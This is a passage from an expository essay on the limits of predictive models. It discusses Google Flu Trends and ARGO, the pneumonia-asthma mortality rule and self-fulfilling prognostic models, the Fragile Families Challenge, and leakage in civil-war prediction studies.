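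Correlation barely reflected these errors. For 2012–13, Olson and colleagues found an R squared of 0.90 between Google's estimates and the official figures. Their R squared is the square of the correlation, which ignores scale, so estimates that were double the truth every week would score 1. In New York City in spring 2009, R squared was 0.78, although Google's estimate rose by only about 0.05 points for every point of real increase. Google had chosen its queries by correlation, and its researchers later cited high correlations as evidence that the system worked.

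### Two-week-old figures did better

Lazer's team compared Google Flu Trends with a simple projection of current flu levels based only on two-week-old CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern. The average error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for the projection. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Google's. The searches did contain useful information, though, because a model that combined them with the CDC figures had an average error of 0.232.

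*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, the team's follow-up on the next winter, notes that the model's earlier errors were seasonal and that one week's error helped predict the next. Google's engineers could have corrected much of the problem by adding the CDC's recent reports to the model, but they had decided not to.

### Bad terms or changed searching

Lazer's team blamed the model's errors on both the way Google had chosen its terms and later changes in how people searched. The evidence for badly chosen terms is strongest for 2009. Cook and colleagues tested individual queries and found that "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures through the pandemic, while searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level that past winters implied. People with flu in June may have had fewer complications, or may have searched differently. Either way, the model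 had relied on queries that accompany winter flu. Such queries can't fully explain the errors in 2012–13, when most of the model's queries were about flu itself.

Some invented numbers show how changes in searching could mislead even a model with sensible terms. Suppose that in a normal week, 100 of every 1,000 people with flu search for it, and so does 1 of every 1,000 people without it. If 4% of the population has flu, there are about 5 searches per 1,000 people. Now consider two changes:

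- News reports worry healthy people, and 5 in every 1,000 of them search. The total rises to 8.8.
- The search engine starts suggesting related searches, and people with flu make twice as many. The total rises to 9.0.

In both cases, a model fitted to normal weeks would estimate that about 8% of people have flu, twice the true share. The search totals don't show which change happened, or whether flu really has doubled.

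Google attributed the overestimates to news coverage. Copeland and colleagues say that Google's filters removed sudden jumps in searches, which usually last three to seven days after a news story, but missed a surge that lasted all season. Lazer's team replied that one winter of panic can't explain two years of overestimates, and that the 2009 model had coped with earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu. The second point is weaker than it seems, because Google had used data from both periods to fit that model.

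Lazer's team put more weight on changes to the search engine. Google had begun suggesting additional searches by June 2011 and possible diagnoses by February 2012, and searches for flu treatments, or for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google announced 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so some change will precede almost any error. The researchers also found the suspicious searches with Google Correlate, a tool that looks for queries matching a given series, and this matching method had caused the original trouble. They couldn't check further because Google kept the query list secret. Google had a reason for this, since traffic on one of the queries jumped in 2008 after the New York Times printed it.

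Google's retraining test suggests the error had more than one cause. Refitting the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate for the week of 13 January from 10.56% to 8.21%. Outdated coefficients and terms therefore account for about two-fifths of that week's error. The rest came from something the earlier data didn't contain, or from the design of the model.

### Refitting every week

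If the link between searches and flu keeps changing, one remedy is to re-estimate it regularly. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model, ARGO, that does this. It estimates the current week's flu activity from the CDC's past figures and about 100 search terms, each with its own weight. Every week it refits all the weights to the most recent two years of data, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero, leaving an average of 14 search terms.

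The table gives each method's typical error (root mean square) as a multiple of the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure:

| Period | Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

ARGO beat the baseline in every period. Yang and colleagues calculated ARGO's estimates afterwards, but gave the model only the data available at the time. Google had improved its own system by the last two winters, but in 2015 it announced it would shut the service down. Later versions of ARGO covered smaller areas. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) cut the error of regional estimates by 30% compared with the best alternative they tested.

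Refitting a model to new data shortens its failures but does not prevent them. ARGO underestimated flu in the first week of the 2009 pandemic, then gave more weight to searches and less to past flu figures. In 2012–13 the surge in searches distorted its estimates as well, and it placed the peak one week late, compared with about four weeks for Google Flu Trends. It could recover only because the CDC kept publishing the figures that search data were supposed to predict. Yang and colleagues expect that an abrupt change to the search engine would affect ARGO too.

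### Flu forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The CDC now runs a yearly challenge called FluSight, in which teams forecast hospital admissions for flu up to several weeks ahead. For the 2025–26 season, Google Research submitted weekly forecasts for every state using Empirical Research Assistance, an AI system that writes and revises many candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best. Like Google Flu Trends, this method screens many candidates, but the CDC checked its forecasts against admissions that had not yet happened when Google submitted them. The forecasts ranked first in the CDC's evaluation, as Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*.

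The field as a whole did less well. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) assessed 39 models, and only 12 beat the no-change baseline in every jurisdiction. The CDC's ensemble came seventh. It predicted neither the steep rise in late December nor the fall in mid-January.

A model's strong performance in one flu season is also a poor guide to its performance in the next. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, adapted an image-generating model to treat a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and fill in the missing part. It ranked 24th of 27 models on average error in the 2023–24 challenge and first of 36 in 2024–25. Even then it was badly overconfident, and the ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained 53%. It worked best when 70% of its training examples came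 from simulated epidemics, because only 20 real examples were available. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) found that no type of model was consistently best and that ensembles were the most reliable.

Search data now play a smaller part in flu forecasting. When Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, tried adding outside data to its flu model, records of emergency department visits helped more than Google searches for symptoms. Those records count patients, so they don't depend on what the news or a search engine prompts healthy people to type.

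Ginsberg and colleagues had foreseen some of this. Their 2009 paper warned that panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause false alarms. They must have reached that warning by thinking about why people search, because they couldn't have inferred it from the correlation, which was 0.97 less than a year before the system missed a pandemic. A correlation without a known mechanism doesn't show which conditions it depends on, so it can't be used to predict when it will fail. The warning was also incomplete, since it covered only errors from too many searches, and the system's first real test produced too few.

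## Pneumonia patients with asthma: a correct prediction that would mislead doctors

Google Flu Trends went wrong when people began to search differently. A model can also mislead its users when nothing has changed and every pattern it relies on is real. In the best-known example, from the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home.

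### Choosing whom to send home

In 1987 American hospitals admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia. Treating many of them at home would have been cheaper and more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of identifying these patients. The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals, where about 11% of the patients died. Each record held 46 facts from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted their models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

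A doctor using such a model would worry most about patients it wrongly rated as safe, so the researchers measured how many of the patients rated safest had died. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight models' death rates also stayed within one percentage point of each other, although one model was a neural network with about 600 parameters and another was a logistic regression with ten.

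The neural network's lead was much bigger on a second set of patients, though it may be overstated. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Its models predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. Each model was scored by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a dire outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.86, a set of simple if-then rules 0.85, and logistic regression 0.77. But logistic regression had scored 0.83 with half as many patients to learn from, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that the way they chose its variables spoiled the final version.

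In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who built the rules, used the 14,199 hospital records and told their program how much worse it was to call a dying patient low-risk than to call a survivor high-risk. When both errors had equal weight, the program called 98.9% of the test patients low-risk and was right 90% of the time, about the same as if it had called everyone low-risk. When the first error had 30 times the weight, the program called only 35% of patients low-risk. Its overall accuracy fell to 45%, but 99% of the patients it called low-risk survived, which was the level the project's doctors wanted.

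### The rule about asthma

Anyone could read these rules. One predicted that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level would survive. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in someone with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals therefore usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A rule that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma matched the records, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission because it counted asthma as a reason to send someone home.

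The explanation is less firmly established than its many retellings suggest. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017), who had worked on the neural networks, recalls that the project's doctors said the rule was "probably" a true pattern. One possible reason they gave was intensive care, and another was that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and get to a doctor sooner. The difference matters because a patient sent home would keep the advantage of having come in early but lose the benefit of intensive care. Caruana gives no figures for how much each contributed. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention the rule, but the pattern is not in doubt, since Caruana's team found it again when they fitted a new model to the 14,199 records in 2015.

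### The same patients at home

Some invented figures show why a correct rule can give bad advice. Suppose that a hospital admits all its pneumonia patients and puts those with asthma in intensive care. The bottom two rows of the table describe what would happen if doctors sent the patients home instead:

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Die under the usual hospital care | 5% | 11% |
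| Would die at home | 20% | 13% |
| Extra deaths per 100 patients at home | 15 | 2 |

A model fitted to the hospital's records learns the top row and ranks patients with asthma as the safer group. The middle row shows the reverse ranking. The bottom row matters most to a doctor with too few beds, because it shows how much a bed reduces the risk of death. If the hospital needed to free 100 beds and sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it would send home 100 people with asthma, and 15 more of them would die than if they had stayed. Sending home 100 of the other patients instead would cause two extra deaths.

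The model correctly estimates the risk of death for patients who have asthma and receive the care that such patients usually receive. The second condition is easy to miss because nobody entered it explicitly, but the effect of treatment is already included in the recorded outcomes. The records contain only what happened under usual care, not what would happen if doctors changed that care.

More records from the same hospitals would have made the estimated 5% death rate among patients with asthma more precise, but would not have exposed the problem. Testing on held-out patients would have confirmed the rule, because those patients had received the same care. Cooper and colleagues found in 1997 that their neural network hardly improved after the first 3,000 cases. The data lacked patients with asthma whom doctors had treated differently.

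The researchers wrote that the ideal data would come from assigning patients to hospital or home at random, which would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They therefore assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is reasonable for an otherwise healthy 25-year-old who needs little more than antibiotics, but it fails for patients whose risk in hospital is low because of the care they receive there.

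The later data set helped in part, because it counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as a dire outcome. A patient whom intensive care had rescued from respiratory failure therefore no longer looked safe, but one whom doctors had sent there as a precaution still could. The data included some patients treated at home, but the assumption was still needed. At the cut-off that Cooper and colleagues examined, the neural network rated 394 of the 686 test patients as safe to treat at home, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280 patients, of whom five (1.8%) had one. The network therefore appeared to send more people home at no extra risk, and the researchers estimated that using it nationwide could save about $1.5 billion a year.

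But 132 of those 394 patients had been treated in hospital. If hospital care had prevented a dire outcome in just three of them, the network's true rate of dire outcomes would have been 2.0%, higher than the doctors' rate. Cooper and colleagues state the assumption and call their estimates preliminary.

### How a doctor could see the error

The team decided not to try the neural network on real patients. It had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove that, such as refitting it without asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they hadn't thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive extra care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person can find the weight it gives asthma and change it by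 hand.

The model that Caruana's team fitted in 2015 is a more flexible version of the same idea:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of variables

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. An increase of 1 in the total multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so choosing a model that people could read did not reduce accuracy in this case.

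In its graphs, asthma lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana later added heart disease. Nobody had noticed these other patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program happened to produce no rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these other patterns have the same cause as the asthma rule.

The discovery took both a readable model and somebody who knew medicine. A statistician without medical knowledge could have read the asthma rule and seen nothing odd in it. The neural network's 600 weights could have been just as uninformative to a lung specialist. The readable model was still not mechanistic, since Caruana and colleagues stress that their curves show correlations and that some would change if they added or removed other variables.

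Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats people with asthma as average patients. In the invented example, that would put their risk at around 11%, although it would be 20% if they stayed at home. Redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma raises the risk, which the records don't show. Caruana advises against leaving asthma out of the data. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the variables, so a model could pick up part of the same pattern through them, and the problem would be much harder to spot.

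### Predictions that make themselves true

If doctors had followed the asthma rule, people with asthma would have died at a far higher rate than the model predicted, and someone might have noticed the problem, though only after the deaths. Other harmful predictions are harder to detect because they come true when people act on them.

The 2015 model's age curve suggests how this could happen. The predicted risk of death jumps at about 86. Caruana and colleagues say that this may be an accident of the fitting, or that doctors may treat people over 85 differently. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human behaviour or policy. If doctors treat the very old less intensively and more of them die as a result, a model fitted to the records will give them a high risk. A doctor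 who takes that as a sign that treatment is futile will treat them even less intensively, and the next set of records will match the model's prediction.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, named the problem. Another invented example shows how well such a model can score. A hospital gives a gruelling treatment to 1,000 cancer patients. Half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of these die within a year, compared with 20% of the rest. Without the treatment, 60% of those with fast-growing tumours would die. A model fitted to the records correctly predicts risks of 40% and 20%. The hospital then decides to spare everyone with a predicted risk above 30% a treatment that seems to do them little good. In the next 1,000 patients, deaths among those with fast-growing tumours rise from 200 to 300.

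The model's AUC rises too, from 0.62 to 0.71, because the patients it rated as high-risk now die even more often than the others. An evaluator who looked only at this score would conclude that the model worked better in practice than in development. Checking its calibration, or whether 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% die, would reveal a problem. But the evaluator might well conclude that the model was out of date and refit it to the new records. It would then predict 60% and 20%, pass both checks, and give the hospital a stronger reason to withhold the treatment. Regular refitting kept flu estimates accurate, but here it would remove the miscalibration, which was the only sign of the problem.

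A model can stay perfectly calibrated without helping patients. If 40% of the patients in a risk group died before the hospital used the model and 40% of similar patients die afterwards, the model has not reduced deaths in that group. A model meant to change what doctors do should be judged by how patients fare with and without it. Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 to test this by giving the predictions to some doctors, chosen at random, and not to others. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians a model's predictions of mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. So a model that predicts deaths under existing care can be useful, at least to doctors who know other things about the patient and can overrule it.

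### When a prediction is enough

Caruana points out that a health insurer would want the asthma rule. An insurer needs to know how many customers will die under the care they will actually get, and it has no plans to change that care, so a "repaired" model would be worse for this purpose.

Some decisions that do change things also need only a prediction. Grote and Buchholz, in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, take an example from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. A policymaker who is thinking of paying for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work already knows what umbrellas do and needs only the chance of rain. Grote and Buchholz argue that many decisions resemble the choice about the umbrella and that a purely predictive model can guide them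 if certain conditions hold:

- The people deciding know how much each kind of error costs.
- The outcome is narrow enough to measure well, and there are plenty of past cases.
- The task is routine and the surrounding conditions are stable, which rules out something like the spread of a new virus.
- They already know what to do once they have the prediction.

An alarm in an intensive care unit meets these conditions fairly well. Grote and Buchholz describe a model that uses bedside-monitor measurements to warn of circulatory failure. The equipment rarely changes, and the doctor who answers the alarm knows how to treat the patient.

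Doctors know that hospitals help people with pneumonia, just as we know that umbrellas keep people dry. But an umbrella works about equally well for everybody, while hospital care helps some patients far more than others, and doctors need to know which patients it helps most. Past admission decisions also affected which pneumonia patients died, whereas carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain in past weather records. Grote and Buchholz's conditions therefore also need to require that the action did not affect the outcomes in the data, or that someone can allow for its effect.

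Grote and Buchholz's main case study shows how researchers can partly allow for this problem. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer used records of 250,000 emergency visits to predict who would test positive for a heart attack. They found that doctors tested many low-risk patients and failed to test many high-risk ones. The records contain no test results for untested patients, so the researchers checked whether those patients had serious heart trouble in the following 30 days. They also found that doctors who test less test fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones, which counts against simply paying for fewer tests. The predictions helped rule out that policy, but Grote and Buchholz admit that the predictions did not point to a good one, apart from showing them to doctors, and that finding one may take causal methods.

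Other researchers think this concedes the main point. Grote and Buchholz cite the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues, who hold that a predictive model can show that a decision is needed but not which decision to make. Grote and Buchholz reply that causal methods have a weakness too, because they often assume that researchers have measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, add that being convinced that prediction can't replace causal knowledge is no reason to forbid people to try, though they advise caution.

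Before using a model to predict pneumonia risk, a hospital could check how many of the patients the model rates safest had been in intensive care. A high number would be a warning that treatment had produced the low risk. The check would take little work, and nobody would have to think of asthma first.

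## Life outcomes and civil wars: how far social science can predict

The models fitted to pneumonia records predicted deaths well, but a hospital could have done harm by acting on the predictions. Sociologists have many explanations of why some children do better in life than others, but they had rarely tested whether these explanations help predict what will happen to a particular child. When they tested this, neither the explanations nor the fitted models predicted very well.

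### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was one, three, five, nine and fifteen. They also questioned teachers and the children themselves, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. More than 750 published articles had used the data by the time the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues at Princeton reported on a contest based on it.

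*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 prediction contest. The organisers gave every team the same 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families, and the teams had to predict those outcomes for the other half. A public leaderboard scored entries on an eighth of the families during the contest. The organisers withheld the outcomes of the remaining three-eighths until the end, so overfitting could not produce a high score on those families. The 160 teams used methods ranging from linear regression to neural networks, so low scores could not be blamed on one researcher's lack of skill.

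The best entry for each outcome, as Salganik and colleagues report, had these scores:

| Outcome at age 15 | How the study measured it | Best R squared on held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Eleven questions to the caregiver, such as whether they went hungry for lack of money | 0.23 |
| Grades | The child's own report for four subjects, averaged on a scale from 1 to 4 | 0.19 |
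| Grit | How far the child agreed with four statements, such as "I am a hard worker" | 0.06 |
| Eviction | Whether the family had lost its home for not paying the rent or mortgage | 0.05 |
| Job training | Whether the caregiver had taken part in any since the child was nine | 0.05 |
| Layoff | Whether an employer had laid off the caregiver since the child was nine | 0.03 |

An R squared of 0.19 is a small improvement on predicting the average grade for every child. The typical (root mean square) error was about 0.59 of a grade point for the best entry, compared with about 0.65 with that method. A good fit to the families with known outcomes did not indicate accurate predictions for the held-out families. Some entries had an R squared close to 1 on the first group and close to 0 on the second.

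The entries also barely improved on a much simpler model, an ordinary regression on four variables that the organisers had asked an expert to choose. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This regression beat many of the 160 entries. A later reanalysis, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)...* (2025), gives slightly different figures for the three yes-or-no outcomes. The regression scored 0.009 on layoffs, 0.049 on job training and 0.014 on evictions, while the best entries scored 0.028, 0.050 and 0.044. The reanalysis also expresses the improvement as a gambler's edge. Someone who used the best entry's predictions to bet on layoffs, at odds set by the four-variable model, would have an edge of about 1%, similar to the edge in blackjack. For evictions, the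 edge would be half that.

The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. All the teams had trouble predicting outcomes for the same children, mainly those with unusually high or low grades. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview for the *Harvard Data Science Review* that he had been really surprised: "I guess I must have thought that machine learning was somehow magic." He had also hoped the contest would turn up neglected variables that predicted well, which sociologists could then study, but none clearly emerged.

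### Two kinds of error

Salganik's group then tried to find out why the predictions had missed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, start from children who look identical in the data because they have the same value on every variable. A model has to give all of these children the same prediction, and the best it can do is their average outcome. Its error therefore has two parts:

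expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes within such a group. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the group's true average. If half the children in a group have a grade average of 2.0 and the other half 3.0, the best prediction is 2.5. It is wrong by 0.5 for every child, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29. In Shmueli's formula, irreducible error is the noise, and learning error is the bias and the estimation variance together.

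A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. The irreducible error can't be reduced using these variables, but a new survey question that separated the 2.0 children from the 3.0 children would eliminate it.

To see where this error came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose child had done much better or much worse than the best entry predicted. The main interviewer did not know each child's predicted or actual grades.

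One of the children was Bella, whom *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) also describes. The best entry predicted a grade average of 3.06 for her, but she reported 1.50. After the age-nine survey, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school, none of which a question at age nine could have captured. The prediction for Charles was 3.15, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term that counted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs.

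In other cases the survey could have recorded the relevant fact but did not. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents and an aunt helped too. Hennessey reported 1.25 against a predicted 2.71. At nine she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, which put her in the same category as children whose relationships with their mothers were much less violent.

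Asking more questions, as these stories suggest, also makes it harder for a model to learn. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every child therefore has a unique combination of answers, and a model has to estimate the average outcome for that combination from children whose answers differ in some way. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. The teams had 2,121 families to learn from, and only 1,165 of those had a recorded grade average.

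Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate how much of the error was irreducible and how much was learning error. The agreement among 160 teams doesn't show that most of it was irreducible, because all the teams learned from the same families and may have shared the same learning error. The interviews don't settle the question either. A family can find a reason for almost any surprising grade after the fact, and nobody knows what Bella's grades would have been if her father had lived. Some children whose grades the best entry got right probably also experienced a death or had a helpful neighbour.

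### More outcomes and more people

One possible objection is that the organisers happened to pick six unusually unpredictable outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) addresses this by fitting thousands of models to each of nearly 500 outcomes from a rich, long-running survey, covering education, money, health and social relationships. The predictions were generally poor.

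Another objection is that a few thousand families are too few. Some governments keep registers of their whole population, and in the Netherlands researchers ran a contest to predict who would have a child in the next few years, using either a survey or the national registers. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports the results as F1 scores, which combine two shares:

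F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of predicted parents who had a child, and R is the share of actual parents whom the model identified. The best entry based on the registers scored 0.59. If P and R were equal, the model would have missed about four in ten parents, and about four in ten of the people it picked would have had no child. This score is better than chance. If a fifth of people had a child, for example, predicting a birth for everybody would score 0.33.

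The winning team used CatBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and about 100 variables chosen by thinking about what matters for having children. Another team turned each person's register entries into a written biography, or "book of life", and fine-tuned an open-weight language model on these texts. The model scored 0.57. The contest's limit on computing power forced the team to compress the biographies, so the approach might do better with more computing power. Still, if small samples had been the main obstacle to prediction, national registers should have helped a great deal. The registers probably leave much of the irreducible error in place because they don't record whether a couple wants a child.

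Some outcomes, such as death, are easier to predict. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer on Danish registers, treating each life as a sequence of events such as jobs, moves and diagnoses. It was better than the older methods they compared it with at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Registers contain more of the relevant information for this outcome, since many deaths follow recorded illness.

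### Weak predictions and true causes

Salganik and colleagues see three ways to reconcile 750 articles with such poor predictions. Perhaps sociologists understand children's lives much less well than they thought. Perhaps prediction is a bad measure of understanding. Or perhaps their understanding is right but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives should be hard to predict, of the kind meteorologists have for weather.

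Researchers usually call a link "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. In a sample of 4,242 families, any correlation above about 0.03 passes this test. Its R squared is 0.03², or 0.0009, so a factor can be significant and still account for less than a thousandth of the variation among children. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) observe in *The worst of both worlds* that researchers often assume a model that explains well will also predict well. But a significant effect of family instability on grades, for example, does not show that anyone could use it to tell which children will struggle.

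But a tiny R squared doesn't show that a cause is unreal or unimportant. In the Physicians' Health Study, whose first results appeared in 1988, researchers randomly assigned 22,071 American doctors to take either aspirin or a placebo. There were 104 heart attacks among the 11,037 doctors on aspirin and 189 among the 11,034 on the placebo. Aspirin cut the risk by about 45%, and the random assignment leaves little doubt that it was the cause. Yet the R squared is about 0.001. Heart attacks were rare in both groups, so the best yes-or-no prediction for every doctor was "no heart attack", with or without aspirin.

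Whether the Challenge counts against a theory therefore depends on what the theory claims. The results are compatible with the claim that eviction lowers children's grades by a certain amount on average, but they count against the claim that a child's circumstances by age nine largely determine how the child will do at fifteen, at least for these outcomes and this population. Sociologists sometimes treat predictability as a measure of how rigid a society is, and by that measure low predictive accuracy is partly encouraging.

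Groups can be predictable even when their members aren't. In the essay *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) recalls that the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quételet was struck by the "terrifying regularity" of yearly crime and suicide figures. If each of a million people independently has a 2% chance of some event, the expected total is 20,000, and the actual total will usually be within about 300 of that. A forecaster can therefore usually predict the total to within 1.5% without knowing who will be affected. A government deciding how many places to fund in a programme for struggling teenagers may need only the total, but a social worker deciding about one family needs a prediction for that family. Salganik and colleagues advise officials to check first whether a complex model is accurate enough for the decision, and whether it beats a simple one.

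### Civil wars and leaked answers

Political scientists seemed to have found that complex models were clearly better at predicting civil wars. Civil wars begin in fewer than 2% of country-years (one country in one year), and logistic regressions based on theories about poverty, terrain and weak governments had not predicted them well. From 2016 onwards, several papers reported that random forests and similar methods did far better.

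Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reran these analyses for *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They found that the complex models' apparent advantage came from leakage, meaning that information from the test data had reached the fitting stage, or that the model had received information it would not have in real use. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regressions. In one influential paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the fitting and test data together, and two later papers reused the filled-in data. Another paper's models included variables that stood in for the outcome.

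An invented example shows how filling in gaps can leak the answer. Suppose a data set has 1,000 country-years, with 20 civil wars, and a column for farm exports is empty in 90% of the rows. The recorded values range from 0% to 60% and are unrelated to war. A program fills each gap with the average of similar rows, judging similarity partly by whether a war began. By chance, the two recorded war rows average 33% and the peaceful ones 28%. The program therefore writes 33% into the other 18 war rows and 28% into the empty peaceful rows, including those set aside for testing.

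A random forest can learn that a value of exactly 33 means war, and it will find about nine in ten of the wars in the test rows. A logistic regression gains much less, because it can only make the risk rise or fall steadily with the export figure, and plenty of peaceful countries have figures above 33. The forest looks far better than the regression, but nobody can use it to forecast next year's wars, because filling in the gaps requires knowing which countries will be at war. If the researchers filled the gaps without using the outcome, the column would not help predict war, and the forest would lose its advantage.

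Leakage can also occur when researchers split the data at random. The rows for Sudan in 1983 and 1984 are very similar, so if one is in the fitting data and the other in the test data, a flexible model can score well by memorizing Sudan's data. A forecaster has no data from later years, so it is fairer to fit the model to earlier years and test it on later ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. A held-out test set, the usual defence against overfitting, fails in these cases because the researchers handle the test data themselves. The Fragile Families Challenge was much safer in this respect because no team had the held-out outcomes. About 73% of the entries in its data were empty, and the teams put a lot of effort into filling them, but they could not use the held-out outcomes to do so.

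Hullman and colleagues compare machine learning with experimental psychology, where many published findings have failed to replicate. Psychologists have trusted randomisation and significance tests too much, and machine-learning researchers have relied too heavily on splitting their data. In both fields, researchers who try many ways of preparing the data and keep the one that gives the best result can fool themselves without doing anything that feels dishonest.

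### Combining prediction with explanation

A group that included Salganik proposed in 2021 that social scientists should stop choosing between the two aims. Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues, in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, sort research by two questions. Does the researcher care about particular causes or about the outcome as a whole? And does the claim apply only while conditions stay the same, or also after someone intervenes or conditions change? The table fills in their four kinds of research with questions about school grades:

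| | Conditions stay the same | Someone intervenes, or conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in particular causes | Descriptive: how do grades differ between children of married and unmarried parents? | Explanatory: does giving poor mothers money raise their children's grades? |
| Interest in the outcome | Predictive: what grades will this child get? | Integrative: what grades will this child get if the mother receives money? |

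They argue that integrative research is rare and deserves more effort, and they ask researchers to label the kind of claim they are making. The Challenge belongs in the bottom left of the table and the aspirin trial in the top right, so neither can replace the other.

Integrative models are harder to build than predictive ones. Suppose that in a survey, grades are 0.05 points higher for each extra $1,000 of family income, but the money itself adds only 0.01. The rest of the difference exists because better-educated parents both earn more and help more with homework. A model fitted to the survey would predict grades well among families whose income nobody had changed. If a charity then gave $5,000 to randomly chosen families, the model would predict a gain of 0.25 points, but the real gain would be 0.05. Researchers could expose the error by asking every team to submit predictions for both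 groups before the trial ended.

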